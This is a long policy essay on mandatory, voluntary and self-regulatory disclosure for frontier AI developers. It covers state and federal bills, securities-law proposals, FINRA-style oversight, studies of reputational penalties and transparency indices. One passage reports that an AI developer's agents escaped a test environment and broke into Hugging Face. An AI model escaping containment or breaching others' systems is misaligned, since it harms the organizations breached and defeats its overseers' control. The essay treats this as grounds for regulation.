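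Kolt and colleagues describe a voluntary and a compulsory reporting scheme. In the voluntary scheme, developers could pay a deposit and get it back gradually as they reported in good faith, and other companies would see potentially damaging reports only in anonymous form. In the compulsory scheme, the law would penalize negligent or deliberate misreporting, which regulator-approved auditors could help detect. The law would also include a safe harbor, which protects developers from legal liability that arises from taking part. Without it, a company's lawyers might worry that each incident report would become evidence against the company. A legislature would have to draft the safe harbor carefully so that victims could still sue over the incident itself.

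The California Report goes further on public disclosure. Governor Gavin Newsom requested the report in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and more demanding AI safety bill. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) recounts the steps from that veto to California's current law, including the work of the group that wrote the report. The report doesn't endorse any bill. It takes a "trust but verify" approach, in which developers publish information about their data, safety practices, security and testing, and outsiders check it. It recommends a system for reporting harm after release, open to users as well as developers, and legal protection for whistleblowers and independent researchers. Researchers need this protection because many developers' terms of service allow them to ban people who test their models for flaws.

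Bommasani and colleagues expect disclosure to cost little, since companies already produce much of the information for their own use. They believe the industry can become more open without giving up much security or commercial advantage. This is plausible for a company that has published almost nothing, but they don't measure the costs, which would probably rise as the requirements became more detailed. They also accept that transparency alone doesn't compensate anyone or make a model safer.

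### Using securities law

Strauss and colleagues, of the AI Disclosures Project at the Social Science Research Council, would build on the securities disclosure system, which already has standard forms and an enforcement agency. Their model is the SEC's 2023 rule on cybersecurity. It requires listed companies to report a cyber incident on Form 8-K within four business days of deciding it is material, and to describe in their annual reports how they manage cyber risks.

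The project proposes an equivalent for AI. A company would file an 8-K when a model failure or outage had a meaningful effect on its operations, customers, legal compliance or finances. Because the effect on the business would trigger the filing, the SEC wouldn't have to decide which capabilities are dangerous. The company's annual report would cover how it tests and monitors AI systems, who is responsible for them, and how much it depends on outside suppliers. Machine-readable labels would let analysts compare companies.

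The proposal would also cover large private companies. Before the JOBS Act of 2012, a company had to register with the SEC once it had 500 shareholders. The threshold is now 2,000, or 500 who don't meet the wealth or income test for "accredited" investors. An investment vehicle counts as one shareholder however many people have put money into it. Strauss and colleagues would count each of those people, and would cap how much a company can raise privately, for example at $1 billion over its lifetime. Anthropic's decision to go public makes this less urgent in its case, but a company's disclosures to investors shouldn't depend on whether it needs to sell shares.

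Securities law is better at making statements comparable and credible than at protecting bystanders. A test is material if a reasonable investor would care about it. Courts consider both the probability of an event and its size, so even an unlikely disaster can be material, but only the part of the loss that would fall on the company counts. In the hospital example, investors would have little reason to care about the $10 million unless the hospitals could sue.

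### How OpenAI came to ask for mandates

OpenAI now asks for binding rules, but it earlier resisted some of California's. In *Senate Bill 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), it formally opposed the bill, which Newsom later vetoed. A year later, while the legislature was considering SB 53, OpenAI's head of global affairs wrote to Newsom. In that letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) asked the state to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU's Code of Practice or a safety agreement with a US federal agency. The letter didn't name SB 53 or ask for a veto, but if California had agreed, it would have had few duties of its own to enforce against such a developer.

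*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes SB 53 as the law that OpenAI had opposed, but Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* dates that opposition to 2024, when the bill was SB 1047. OpenAI's formal opposition is therefore clearest for SB 1047, while the 2025 letter shows an attempt to soften whatever California passed next.

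In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In August, OpenAI called for amendments to SB 53 that would require developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could breach another organization's security and expose its confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity protections throughout a model's development.

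On September 9 it called for mandatory national rules. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, proposes common testing, independent assessments and incident reporting. He would also require "prompt written notice to affected parties" when a model under development or evaluation gets around another organization's security controls and materially accesses, alters or destroys its protected systems or confidential information. This notice requirement would cover many of the break-ins that the state laws leave out. It would also inform the victims, not just a government office, so that they could change passwords and look for damage.

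Lehane admits that OpenAI had not previously endorsed some of the state bills it now supports, and says the company reconsidered because of the recent jump in capabilities. According to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, on the day of the announcement Newsom signed two of these bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, which set up a framework for independent evaluations and audits of AI systems.

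OpenAI's support for national rules comes with conditions. *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026), published a few days after the Hugging Face attack, describes the company's strategy as "reverse federalism", in which states agree on similar rules and Congress then turns them into a national standard. OpenAI's blueprint for the federal rules would also have them override state laws. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticizes the blueprint for leaving "severe risk" undefined, although its rules on evaluation, whistleblowing and liability all depend on the term. A federal center would develop the missing tests later, with the companies it is supposed to assess. The institute compares this with a 2022 federal law on reporting cyber incidents, which still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years later.

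### Proposals in Congress and the states

Members of Congress have proposed several kinds of mandate. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), introduced in the summer of 2026, covers risk transparency, audits and incident reports. In June, Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte had released a discussion draft on similar subjects. Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal* reports that the draft would also have protected whistleblowers and blocked state laws on model development for three years. CNA's *US House lawmakers release draft bill to prohibit state AI rules* reports that a technology trade group praised the draft, while the consumer group Public Citizen objected to leaving oversight to a federal government that has repeatedly failed to pass AI protections.

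Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act is narrower. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) says developers would have seven days to tell the Commerce Department about dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents. The department would have to report the most serious incidents to congressional leaders within 48 hours. Because developers would report to the government rather than to customers, the bill would do more for national security than for the market.

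Two other bills would make the FTC responsible for mandated disclosure. One, from Representative Don Beyer and two colleagues, would require developers to publish information about training data, computing power, testing and precautions for sensitive topics, according to FedScoop's *Lawmakers want FTC to take on ‘black box’ AI foundation models*. The other, the Senate's AI Systems Transparency Act, covers data collection and safeguards against misuse and dangerous operation. WGMD's *Senator Coons Joins Bipartisan Effort to Increase AI Transparency* reports that companies would have to update their disclosures whenever they released a new model or substantially changed an existing one.

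Senate leaders were also discussing a stronger measure in September. Business Standard's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) describes a plan to let the commerce secretary demand proof that a developer is taking reasonable precautions, and send government auditors to test its products. The president suggested he wouldn't sign new rules for AI.

In October, Anthropic circulated its own draft bill. It would require developers of the most powerful models to test them, publish their findings and accept independent evaluation, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. The government could block a model that posed an imminent risk of catastrophe, but only with a judge's approval. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

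Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, has proposed requiring companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). This matters because a model can speed up its developer's research long before any customer sees it. Under the state laws, developers submit confidential summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use, but they need not say how much of the research AI now does. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) also argues that if only the leading developers know what their best models can do, nobody else can tell whether safety standards have kept up.

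Congress had passed none of these proposals by mid-October, and it was due to adjourn in December. Bills lapse if they haven't passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them. ARI's framework and Anthropic's draft are at an even earlier stage. California's recommendations of November 18 aren't binding yet either.

### Exemptions, confidentiality and gradual introduction

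Most supporters would limit which developers must disclose or what they must publish. Lehane would limit federal safety duties to the handful of well-funded laboratories with the most capable systems, leaving out startups, small developers and researchers far from the frontier. Beyer's bill would exempt fully open-source models and give small and new businesses a three-month grace period. The Senate's AI Systems Transparency Act would cover both open and closed models. The two bills' difference on open models matters because anyone can download one and remove its safeguards.

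On confidentiality, Bommasani and colleagues separate general information about a risk from instructions for exploiting it. The public can learn that a model has a type of weakness, while the companies able to fix it get the details first. Developers can give trade secrets to the government and safely publish anything their competitors already know. The US Constitution also limits disclosure laws, because they compel speech. Courts are more likely to uphold a duty to state facts, such as how many incidents occurred, than a duty to give an opinion on how likely a catastrophe is.

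Strauss and colleagues would start with SEC guidance on how existing rules apply to AI. The agency issued similar guidance on cybersecurity in 2011, twelve years before it adopted a binding rule, and Strauss and colleagues believe the early guidance helped companies adapt easily. AI developers may not have twelve years to prepare, but the SEC could at least issue guidance quickly.

### Do large developers want to burden their rivals?

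Critics argue that large companies ask for regulation because it puts smaller rivals at a disadvantage. Compliance takes a bigger share of a small company's revenue, so a large developer may gain more from its rivals' difficulties than it spends on its own compliance. In his 2025 letter, Lehane acknowledged that larger companies were better able to bear compliance requirements.

He used this as a reason to exempt smaller developers, though, and nearly all the proposals have an exemption or threshold. That protects most startups but does less for a serious challenger, which crosses the threshold just as it begins to compete with the leaders and needs its money for computing power.

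The developers' wish to override state law is probably a better reason for suspicion. Anthropic wrote in June that states should keep full authority to legislate unless there is a strong federal law, and its October draft would displace some state laws, including California's. A company could reasonably accept a federal disclosure duty to avoid fifty different ones, or a stricter one in a state where it has less influence. Whether the public gains depends on how the federal duties compare with the state laws they replace, and on whether states may still go further.

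## The case for self-regulation under government supervision

If developers know best which tests are informative but also gain from lenient rules, it makes sense to let them help write the rules as long as somebody else approves and enforces them. Since the 1930s, US securities law has relied on self-regulatory organizations (SROs), industry bodies that make and enforce rules for their members under a government agency's supervision. Several people now want an SRO for frontier AI.

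### How FINRA works

The usual model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates brokers, the firms that trade securities for customers. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, describes it in detail. (Thomas is a Harvard law student who wants to copy the design, so his account is a favorable one.)

Brokerage firms have to join FINRA, which has more than 3,000 members. Industry fees pay for its $1.3 billion budget, which is almost as large as the SEC's. FINRA writes rules on matters such as protecting customers, supervising employees and keeping records. The SEC requires a majority of FINRA's directors to come from outside the industry and has the final say on the rules. Major rule changes go through public comment and SEC approval, which often takes a few months. Minor changes take effect on publication, and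 the SEC then has 60 days to reverse them.

FINRA also examines its members and investigates suspected violations. It can fine a firm, order it to compensate customers, suspend it or ban it permanently. The firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court.

Compulsory membership is the important feature for disclosure. A trade association's member can refuse a request for information, resign and stay in business. A broker can't do that, because federal law makes membership a condition of trading. FINRA has no power to issue subpoenas, but its Rule 8210 requires members to hand over records and answer questions, and it can ban those who refuse. The SEC's program for supervising large investment banks, which it closed in 2008, was weaker because the banks could opt out.

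### Why developers might want binding rules

Suppose an extra month of safety tests costs a developer $20 million in staff and computing power, plus $80 million in sales lost to rivals that release sooner. The developer values the tests at $50 million because they might prevent an expensive accident. If it runs them alone, it loses $50 million overall. If all developers have to run them, none loses sales to rivals that skip them, and each gains $30 million overall.

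Thomas thinks this problem explains why Anthropic dropped an earlier safety guarantee for new models. The company said that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". He goes too far in claiming that competition left Anthropic no choice, since it could have accepted slower growth. But a common rule would have made the guarantee much easier to keep. A statute would also protect developers from antitrust suits when they agree on safety standards.

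### Hassabis's standards body

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published on July 14, 2026, Google DeepMind chief executive Demis Hassabis proposes a US standards body modeled on FINRA and funded mostly by industry. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. The body would work with federal agencies and the national laboratories to test models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, attempts to get around safeguards, and signs of deception.

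Under Hassabis's proposal, developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the US. Hassabis doesn't specify who would decide that the tests work. Until that decision was made, a developer could choose not to submit a model that it expected to fail. The 30 days also seem to be a maximum, so a developer could submit a model a week before release and still comply.

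The body would decide which models count as "frontier" by their scores on regularly updated benchmarks. Unlike the state laws' heavier duties, this definition wouldn't depend on a company's revenue. It could also cover foreign and open models. Developers would help design the early tests, but the body would eventually write its own and keep them secret so that nobody could train a model to pass them. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), the proposal would also let the body coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the dangers grow.

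### Thomas's design

Thomas would first have Congress pass a statute that creates a supervising agency and requires every developer above certain thresholds to join a self-regulatory organization (SRO). The thresholds could depend on computing power, revenue and research spending. The SRO would be the Frontier Model Forum, an existing industry group that coordinates on risk management. All the major US developers except xAI belonged to it when he wrote in April 2026, but it has no legal authority over them.

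The Forum's rules could set minimum testing periods and require outside audits, publication of safety protocols, or a minimum share of revenue for safety work. Researchers on loan from the developers would help write the technical standards. This design would bind developers from the start, but it would have to wait for Congress, unlike Hassabis's voluntary phase.

The supervising agency would need final authority over both rules and penalties, because the US Constitution limits the government's ability to delegate its powers to private bodies. In 2024, a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably couldn't expel a brokerage firm, Alpine Securities, before the SEC had reviewed the decision. An AI self-regulator that wanted to stop a release overnight might therefore need an agency that could review the decision just as quickly.

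### California's voluntary auditors

California's arrangement is looser. SB 813, which Newsom signed in September, creates state-recognized auditors called independent verification organizations. The enacted text gives a state agency until January 1, 2028 to set the criteria for recognizing them (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). The auditors may charge the developers they assess, but the fee can't depend on the result. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a registry of AI auditors, according to CIO Dive.

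No developer has to hire one of these auditors, whereas Illinois will require large developers to undergo an audit from 2028. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an earlier version of the bill would have had courts presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the injured person who sued could show otherwise. Under the signed law, an audit is only "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a lawsuit. The change gives developers less reason to hire an auditor, but it also prevents them from buying a strong legal defense.

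Thomas criticized the bill in April for giving developers no direct role in setting standards. The signed law partly addresses this by requiring working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies.

| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | Thomas's proposal | SB 813 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who must take part** | Brokers | Nobody at first; later, developers releasing frontier models in the US | Developers above legal thresholds | Nobody |
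| **Who writes the standards** | FINRA, subject to SEC approval | The standards body | Frontier Model Forum, subject to agency approval | The state sets criteria for auditors, who propose their own methods |
| **Who pays** | Industry | Mostly industry | Industry | Developers that hire an auditor |
| **Response to a violation or failed test** | Fine, suspension or ban | Later, no US deployment | Blocked release, fine, suspension or ban | None |
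| **What the public sees** | Disciplinary records | Developers' own model cards, which are encouraged | Safety protocols, if the rules require it | No duty to publish findings |

### One model, step by step

Thomas gives the example of a model that scores above a danger threshold in a test of biological risk. Suppose the threshold is 60% and a developer's new model scores 68%. Under the Forum's rules, the developer has to report the result and run further tests. One might measure whether the model helps untrained people get closer to making a pathogen.

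If the results are bad, the developer has to add safeguards and test again, and the Forum can block the release in the meantime. If the developer releases the model anyway, the Forum can suspend it and impose a fine with the force of federal law. The Forum might hesitate to punish a powerful member, so Congress could also let the supervising agency sue to suspend the model.

Under California's SB 53, by contrast, the developer could release the model if its own safety framework allowed it. An SRO could also address Polinsky and Shavell's doubt that regulators know enough to set the tests, because the industry's researchers would help write them.

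Suspending a model after release works if it runs on its developer's servers, but nobody can recall a model whose weights people have already downloaded, so the tests before release matter much more for open models.

### Can a body judge the companies that fund it?

The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* compares industry funding to the payments credit-rating agencies took from the companies whose bonds they rated, a practice that damaged public trust during the 2008 financial crisis. Even a board with a majority of public representatives can drift toward the industry as those representatives' interests change. The article proposes that neutral sources pay for writing the safety standards, while developers pay for shared testing equipment and software.

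Thomas replies that industry can capture any regulator, and that companies already influence AI policy through lobbying that the public can't see. An SRO would at least make them argue for rules in a public process. The comparison with rating agencies is also inexact, because a company that wanted a better rating could go to another agency, while a broker can't switch from FINRA to a more lenient regulator. The problem is more serious under SB 813, where developers choose and pay their own auditors.

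Even if fees are compulsory, a self-regulatory body with only a few members depends on each of them for a significant share of its budget. FINRA's budget averages less than $450,000 per member firm, so it can risk offending almost any of them. If twelve AI developers split a body's budget equally, each would provide more than 8% of it.

### Would a dozen members have too much power?

Thomas expects an AI body to have perhaps a dozen members, and he accepts that this concentrates power. He wants strong independent directors, protection for whistleblowers and an agency willing to intervene. Since every member would have a seat on the board, a twelve-member body would need at least thirteen outside directors for them to hold a majority. His design calls for a balance between member and outside directors but doesn't require an outside majority.

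The members could also write rules that keep out competitors. In The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), the chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere accuses the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. Thomas thinks compliance costs would hardly matter to companies that spend billions on computing power. This is a good answer on cost, but a rule can exclude a rival in other ways, such as by requiring safeguards that an open model can't have. The agency would have to catch such rules in its review.

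A small membership does have one advantage, which is that an agency can watch twelve companies much more closely than 3,000.

### The Nasdaq and Madoff scandals

Supervised self-regulation has failed badly in finance. In the early 1990s, dealers on the Nasdaq stock market could quote prices in eighths of a dollar. The economists William Christie and Paul Schultz reported in 1994 that, for 70 of 100 heavily traded shares, dealers almost never used odd eighths, such as $20⅛. Avoiding odd eighths kept the gap between their buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, at customers' expense. The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), the SRO responsible for policing these dealers, also owned Nasdaq. The SEC concluded in 1996 that the NASD had failed to enforce its rules properly, and dealers paid about $1 billion to settle investors' lawsuits.

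As Thomas notes, the SEC responded by requiring more diverse boards, with seats for the public. That makes it harder for members to control their regulator, but twelve AI developers could probably reach a tacit agreement more easily than hundreds of dealers. The economists found the pattern in price data available to outsiders, who would have no similar way to check on an AI body if it kept test results confidential.

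Bernard Madoff's firm belonged to the NASD and, from 2007, to its successor, FINRA, while he paid earlier investors with later investors' money. After the fraud collapsed in December 2008, FINRA created a whistleblower office. Thomas argues that Madoff could hide among thousands of brokers, while a dozen AI developers would face closer attention. But Madoff was well known as a former chairman of Nasdaq. The SEC's inspector general found in 2009 that the agency had received six substantive complaints about his business since 1992 but had never properly verified his trades with an independent party. A self-regulatory body for AI could make the same mistake if it relied on developers' scores without running its own tests.

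According to Thomas, the SEC has repeatedly compared self-regulatory organizations (SROs) with the alternatives and concluded that their expertise, flexibility and lower cost outweigh their weaknesses. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader*, Steele (2026) accepts only a narrow role for SROs, alongside public regulation.

### Self-regulation without a supervisor

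The replies to these objections depend heavily on a capable supervisor, which AI doesn't yet have. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White* (2026) found that the federal center for testing AI had $10 million a year and no permanent leader, and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said the White House had asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office.

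In July, the White House was considering a plan based on FINRA. 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* relays a report that the plan stalled after the heads of Meta and Nvidia opposed it, and that the White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves first. The three companies then decided to proceed "without government oversight", according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

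According to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), the authority would probably set standards for testing and incident reports and certify auditors. The companies hoped to launch it by early 2027 but hadn't explained how it would enforce its standards. Unless a law backed the authority, a developer could presumably refuse to join, or leave when complying became expensive. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the White House Accord has no supervising agency either.

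Developers may soon want a statute to protect more than shared tests from antitrust suits. *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* (do Rosario, 2026) describes a proposal for companies to stop at agreed levels of capability until researchers can better understand and monitor their models. Such a statute may have a better chance after the Democrats' victories in the November elections, but President Trump still opposes broad limits on AI development.

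### What supporters concede to the other two positions

Supporters of a supervised SRO agree with defenders of voluntary disclosure that developers' expertise should shape the tests, and that detailed rules in a statute soon go out of date. They also accept that developers can keep sensitive results from customers and competitors, as long as the SRO sees them. Hassabis would also make the first phase voluntary. But he and Thomas both deny that reputation is enough to protect the public in the long run.

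Both proposals would eventually make disclosure compulsory, as supporters of mandates want, and Thomas would also give a government agency the final say. However, they would leave most of the details to the self-regulatory organization (SRO), and neither guarantees that the public will see the test results. A hospital with vulnerable software would have to rely on the SRO to pass on a warning. Neither proposal requires financial reserves. The minimum safety spending that Thomas suggests might prevent some accidents, but it wouldn't compensate people harmed by those that still happened.

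## Whether silence is punished

What frontier developers publish is still largely their own choice. The case for leaving it that way assumes that customers and investors will notice and punish a company that hides something or causes harm. Economists have tested this assumption most thoroughly in finance, where share prices show investors' reactions within days.

### How researchers measure lost reputation

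The usual method is an event study. Suppose a company worth $10 billion admits to misconduct, and its shares fall 6% on a day when the market falls 1%. If the shares normally move in line with the market, the news accounts for a fall of about 5%, or $500 million. If investors expect fines and lawsuits to cost $100 million, researchers attribute the other $400 million to lost reputation, meaning that customers, suppliers and lenders will offer the company worse terms.

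Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, applied this method to false accounting. Their sample is the 585 firms that US authorities pursued for it between 1978 and 2002. They added up each firm's losses relative to the market on the days when news of its case came out. The 384 firms with enough data lost 38% of their value on average and $152.5 billion in total, which the paper divides into three parts:

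- Fines and settlements with shareholders came to $13.6 billion, or about 9%.
- The correction of the inflated accounts explained $37.4 billion, or 25%. The shares would have been worth this much less if the firms had told the truth all along.
- The remaining $101.5 billion, or 67%, is the estimate of lost reputation. It is about 7.5 times the legal penalties.

For every dollar by which a firm had inflated its value, it lost that dollar and another $3.08 when the truth came out. This penalty is severe, but it applies only to firms that get caught. If a firm that escapes detection keeps the dollar, false accounting is profitable on average when the chance of being caught is below about one in four (1 ÷ 4.08). Karpoff and colleagues couldn't establish the real chance because nobody knows how many firms went undetected.

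The estimate of lost reputation also includes any other losses the researchers couldn't subtract, such as the time managers spent on the investigation. A more important limitation for the voluntary position is that these firms had lied in accounts the law required them to keep, and a government agency had pursued them for it. The study shows that investors severely punish exposed lies, but not how they treat a company that never said anything.

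### Harm to customers and harm to outsiders

US cases often last for years, and news leaks out at each stage. *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2017) uses British cases, which provide a cleaner test. Until about 2011, British regulators normally announced a case only once, after finishing it and setting the fine and any compensation. Shareholder lawsuits were also very rare, so investors learned the full legal cost at once.

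The researchers started with 341 announcements from January 2001 to January 2011. They dropped cases that didn't involve a listed company or its subsidiary, those where news had leaked, and those where other news or an unknown compensation bill could have moved the shares. That left 40 cases. For each, they used the previous 260 trading days to estimate how the shares normally moved with the market, then measured the abnormal change from the day before the announcement to the day after.

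| Average, as % of the company's market value | Abnormal change in share price | Fine | Compensation | Change attributed to reputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 40 cases | −1.68 | 0.15 | 0.12 | −1.41 |
| Harm to customers or investors (26 cases) | −2.62 | 0.13 | 0.18 | −2.31 |
| Harm to others (14 cases) | +0.24 | 0.19 | 0 | +0.43 |

The overall reputational loss was about nine times the fine. (The paper's conclusion says nine times the fines and compensation together, but its own figures give about five times for that.)

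The difference between the last two rows matters most for AI. Companies that sold customers unsuitable mortgage policies or delayed giving investors important news suffered a large reputational loss. Companies that broke money-laundering rules, manipulated markets or failed to report transactions suffered no measurable reputational loss, although their average fine was higher. Armour and colleagues attribute this to whether the people harmed do business with the company. Customers who learn that a bank cheats its customers will want better terms or another bank, but they have much less reason to leave if the bank was careless about money laundering by strangers.

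With only 14 cases, the average is uncertain, and the true effect could plausibly be anything from a 2% fall to a rise of more than 2%. However, the difference between the two groups was statistically significant, and the figure for harm to others stayed close to zero when the researchers restored some of the cases they had dropped, bringing the number to 23. In a column for VoxEU, they concluded that regulators should impose much greater penalties for harm to third parties because the market won't punish it.

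Pollution is a better test of harm to outsiders, since its victims are easier to see than those of a late transaction report. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005) found that companies' shares fell on news of environmental violations, but by about as much as the legal penalties would explain. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, a summary of the paper by the asset manager Mirova, describes a sample of 478 violations from 1980 to 2000, in which the first report of an allegation cut the share price by 1.69% on average. In cases with data on penalties, excluding those that first became public at settlement, about a fifth of the loss could be attributed to reputation, but that amount was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

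Those cases predate social media and the growth of ethical investing, so reputation might matter more now. *Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) examined newer cases and found that share prices fell by less than in the older ones, and that the average reputational penalty was still insignificant.

Companies took more steps to improve their reputation after serious environmental or social misconduct, such as an oil spill, according to *Reputation-Building Actions After Corporate Social Irresponsibility* by Cai, Raghunandan and colleagues. The companies aimed most of these steps at consumers, regardless of who had been harmed, so the response to a scandal may not reach the victims.

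The finding probably applies to some AI risks better than others. When depositors learn that their bank handled criminals' money, they learn little about whether their savings are safe. But customers who run a developer's agents on their own networks might punish the developer if those agents break into a stranger's network, because theirs could be next. They have no such reason to punish a developer whose model helped a stranger make a pathogen, unless they expect lawsuits or new laws to disrupt the service.

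### What hedge funds do when disclosure is optional

Hedge funds come closer to a test of whether silence itself is punished. These are private investment funds for institutions and wealthy people, and until 2013 US law barred them from advertising to the public. Many report their monthly returns to commercial databases that potential investors search. Reporting is voluntary, and a fund can stop at any time.

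Researchers can't see the results of silent funds, which don't report to a database. *Inferring Reporting-Related Biases in Hedge Fund Databases from Hedge Fund Equity Holdings* (Agarwal, Fos and Jiang, 2013) used mandatory filings instead. US law requires large investment managers to list their holdings of US shares every quarter, whether or not they report to a database. The researchers matched the lists from 1980 to 2008 to five databases and estimated the performance of both reporting and silent managers.

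Funds tended to start reporting to the databases after unusually good returns, which didn't continue once the funds were listed. After funds stopped reporting, their returns got worse and investors took money out. An investor who relied on the databases would therefore have missed some of the worst months of many funds.

The withdrawals could mean that investors punish silence, as the unravelling argument predicts, or that existing investors, who get their own statements, were reacting to poor returns. Silence can also be innocent, since a fund that has all the money it wants gains little from a listing and loses some secrecy. There is clearer evidence that funds disclosed more readily when they had good news, and that the threat of suspicion didn't stop them from ending their listings.

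Funds that did report returns sometimes changed them later. Patton, Ramadorai and Streatfield (2015), in *Change You Can Believe In?*, compared copies of the databases saved at different dates between 2007 and 2011. If a fund's return for the same month differed between two copies, it had been revised. According to IPE, a trade publication that covered an earlier version of the study, 40% of funds had revised at least one past return. Some revisions were probably honest corrections, but a fund's characteristics partly predicted them, which wouldn't be possible if they were random mistakes. Funds that revised their returns also went on to perform worse than funds that never had.

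This should have usefully warned investors, but only those who had kept the old copies. The databases also concentrated on what funds wanted to sell. Patton (2016) points out in a summary of the research that outsiders still knew little about hedge funds' risks, their need for ready cash or the danger they might pose to the financial system. AI developers would be doing the same if they published benchmark scores but left out how they use their models internally.

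### How much AI developers publish

Two indices track disclosure by AI developers. Researchers at Stanford and other universities produce the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which the California Report cited. It uses 100 indicators, from the sources of a company's training data to the effects of its models in use. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, produces the AI Safety Index, for which a panel of outside experts grades companies on matters such as risk assessment, safety frameworks, governance and information sharing.

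| | Transparency Index, May 2024 (out of 100) | Transparency Index, December 2025 (out of 100) | AI Safety Index, December 2024 | AI Safety Index, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | C | C+ |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | D+ | C+ |
| Google | 47 | 41 | D+ | C |
| Meta | 60 | 31 | F | D |
| xAI | – | 14 | D− | D |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 | – | – |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 | – | – |
| IBM | 64 | 95 | – | – |
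| DeepSeek | – | 32 | – | D |
| Alibaba | – | 26 | – | D− |

The average transparency score fell from 58 to about 40, but part of this fall comes from changes in method. The later edition used revised indicators, with new ones on how companies acquire data and monitor use, and scored a different group of companies, including low-scoring newcomers such as xAI. The AI Safety Index changed too, from 42 indicators and six companies to 35 indicators and eight companies.

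Companies' rankings are more informative than the average scores, since a stricter test affects everyone. The transparency researchers have scored six companies in all three editions since 2023. Meta and OpenAI ranked first and second of the six in 2023, but last and second to last in 2025. The change in indicators may have hurt some companies more than others, but it is unlikely to explain all of such a large reversal. Meta, for example, released its Llama 4 models in 2025 without the kind of technical report it had published for Llama 3.

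Transparency scores fell and safety scores rose for all four companies that appear in every column. Both trends may be real, because the indices measure different things. Developers have published more about their safety policies but less about training data and computing power. Competitors and anyone suing over copyright would find information about data and computing power more useful than information about safety policies.

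The transparency researchers suggest that the leading developers do enough to avoid the embarrassment of a very low score but have little incentive to be the best. The top scores fit this explanation. IBM scored 95, Writer 72 and AI21 Labs 66, and all three sell mainly to businesses, which often need documents to satisfy their own lawyers and regulators. Midjourney, which sells image generation largely to individuals, scored 14. Customers seem to get information when they need it for themselves, and they may also get some of it privately under confidentiality agreements, which neither index covers.

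### Whether companies kept earlier pledges

The predecessor to the White House Accord of 2026 was a set of eight voluntary commitments that the Biden administration obtained from leading AI companies in 2023. They included outside testing, strong security for model weights and public reports on what the companies' models can and can't do. Sixteen companies had signed by mid-2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) scored all sixteen on public evidence that they had kept the commitments.

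OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over half. On the security of model weights, the average was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. A company that scored zero may have kept its promise and preferred not to describe its security. But customers had no public information to show which of these companies had kept their promises, so they couldn't have known which ones to punish.

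A second set of pledges, made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, had a deadline. Companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. By March 2025 the evaluation nonprofit METR had found published frameworks from twelve of the twenty companies that had signed by then. One of the twelve was a draft from xAI, which promised a final version within three months and took about six. Only a handful of companies had frameworks before Seoul, so the pledge probably had some effect.

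### Late and missing system cards

System cards are the easiest commitment to check, because both the model and the card have a publication date. There were four well-known lapses in 2025:

| Model | Release | System or model card | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's deep research | February 2 | February 25 | 23 days |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 25 | April 16 | 22 days |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | April 14 | None | – |
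| xAI's Grok 4 | July 9 | August 20 | 42 days |

The companies explained some of these omissions. Google called the first release of Gemini 2.5 Pro experimental, although the public could already use it. OpenAI said that GPT-4.1 wasn't a frontier model and so didn't need its own card. Both explanations show that a company has wide discretion over when its voluntary promise applies.

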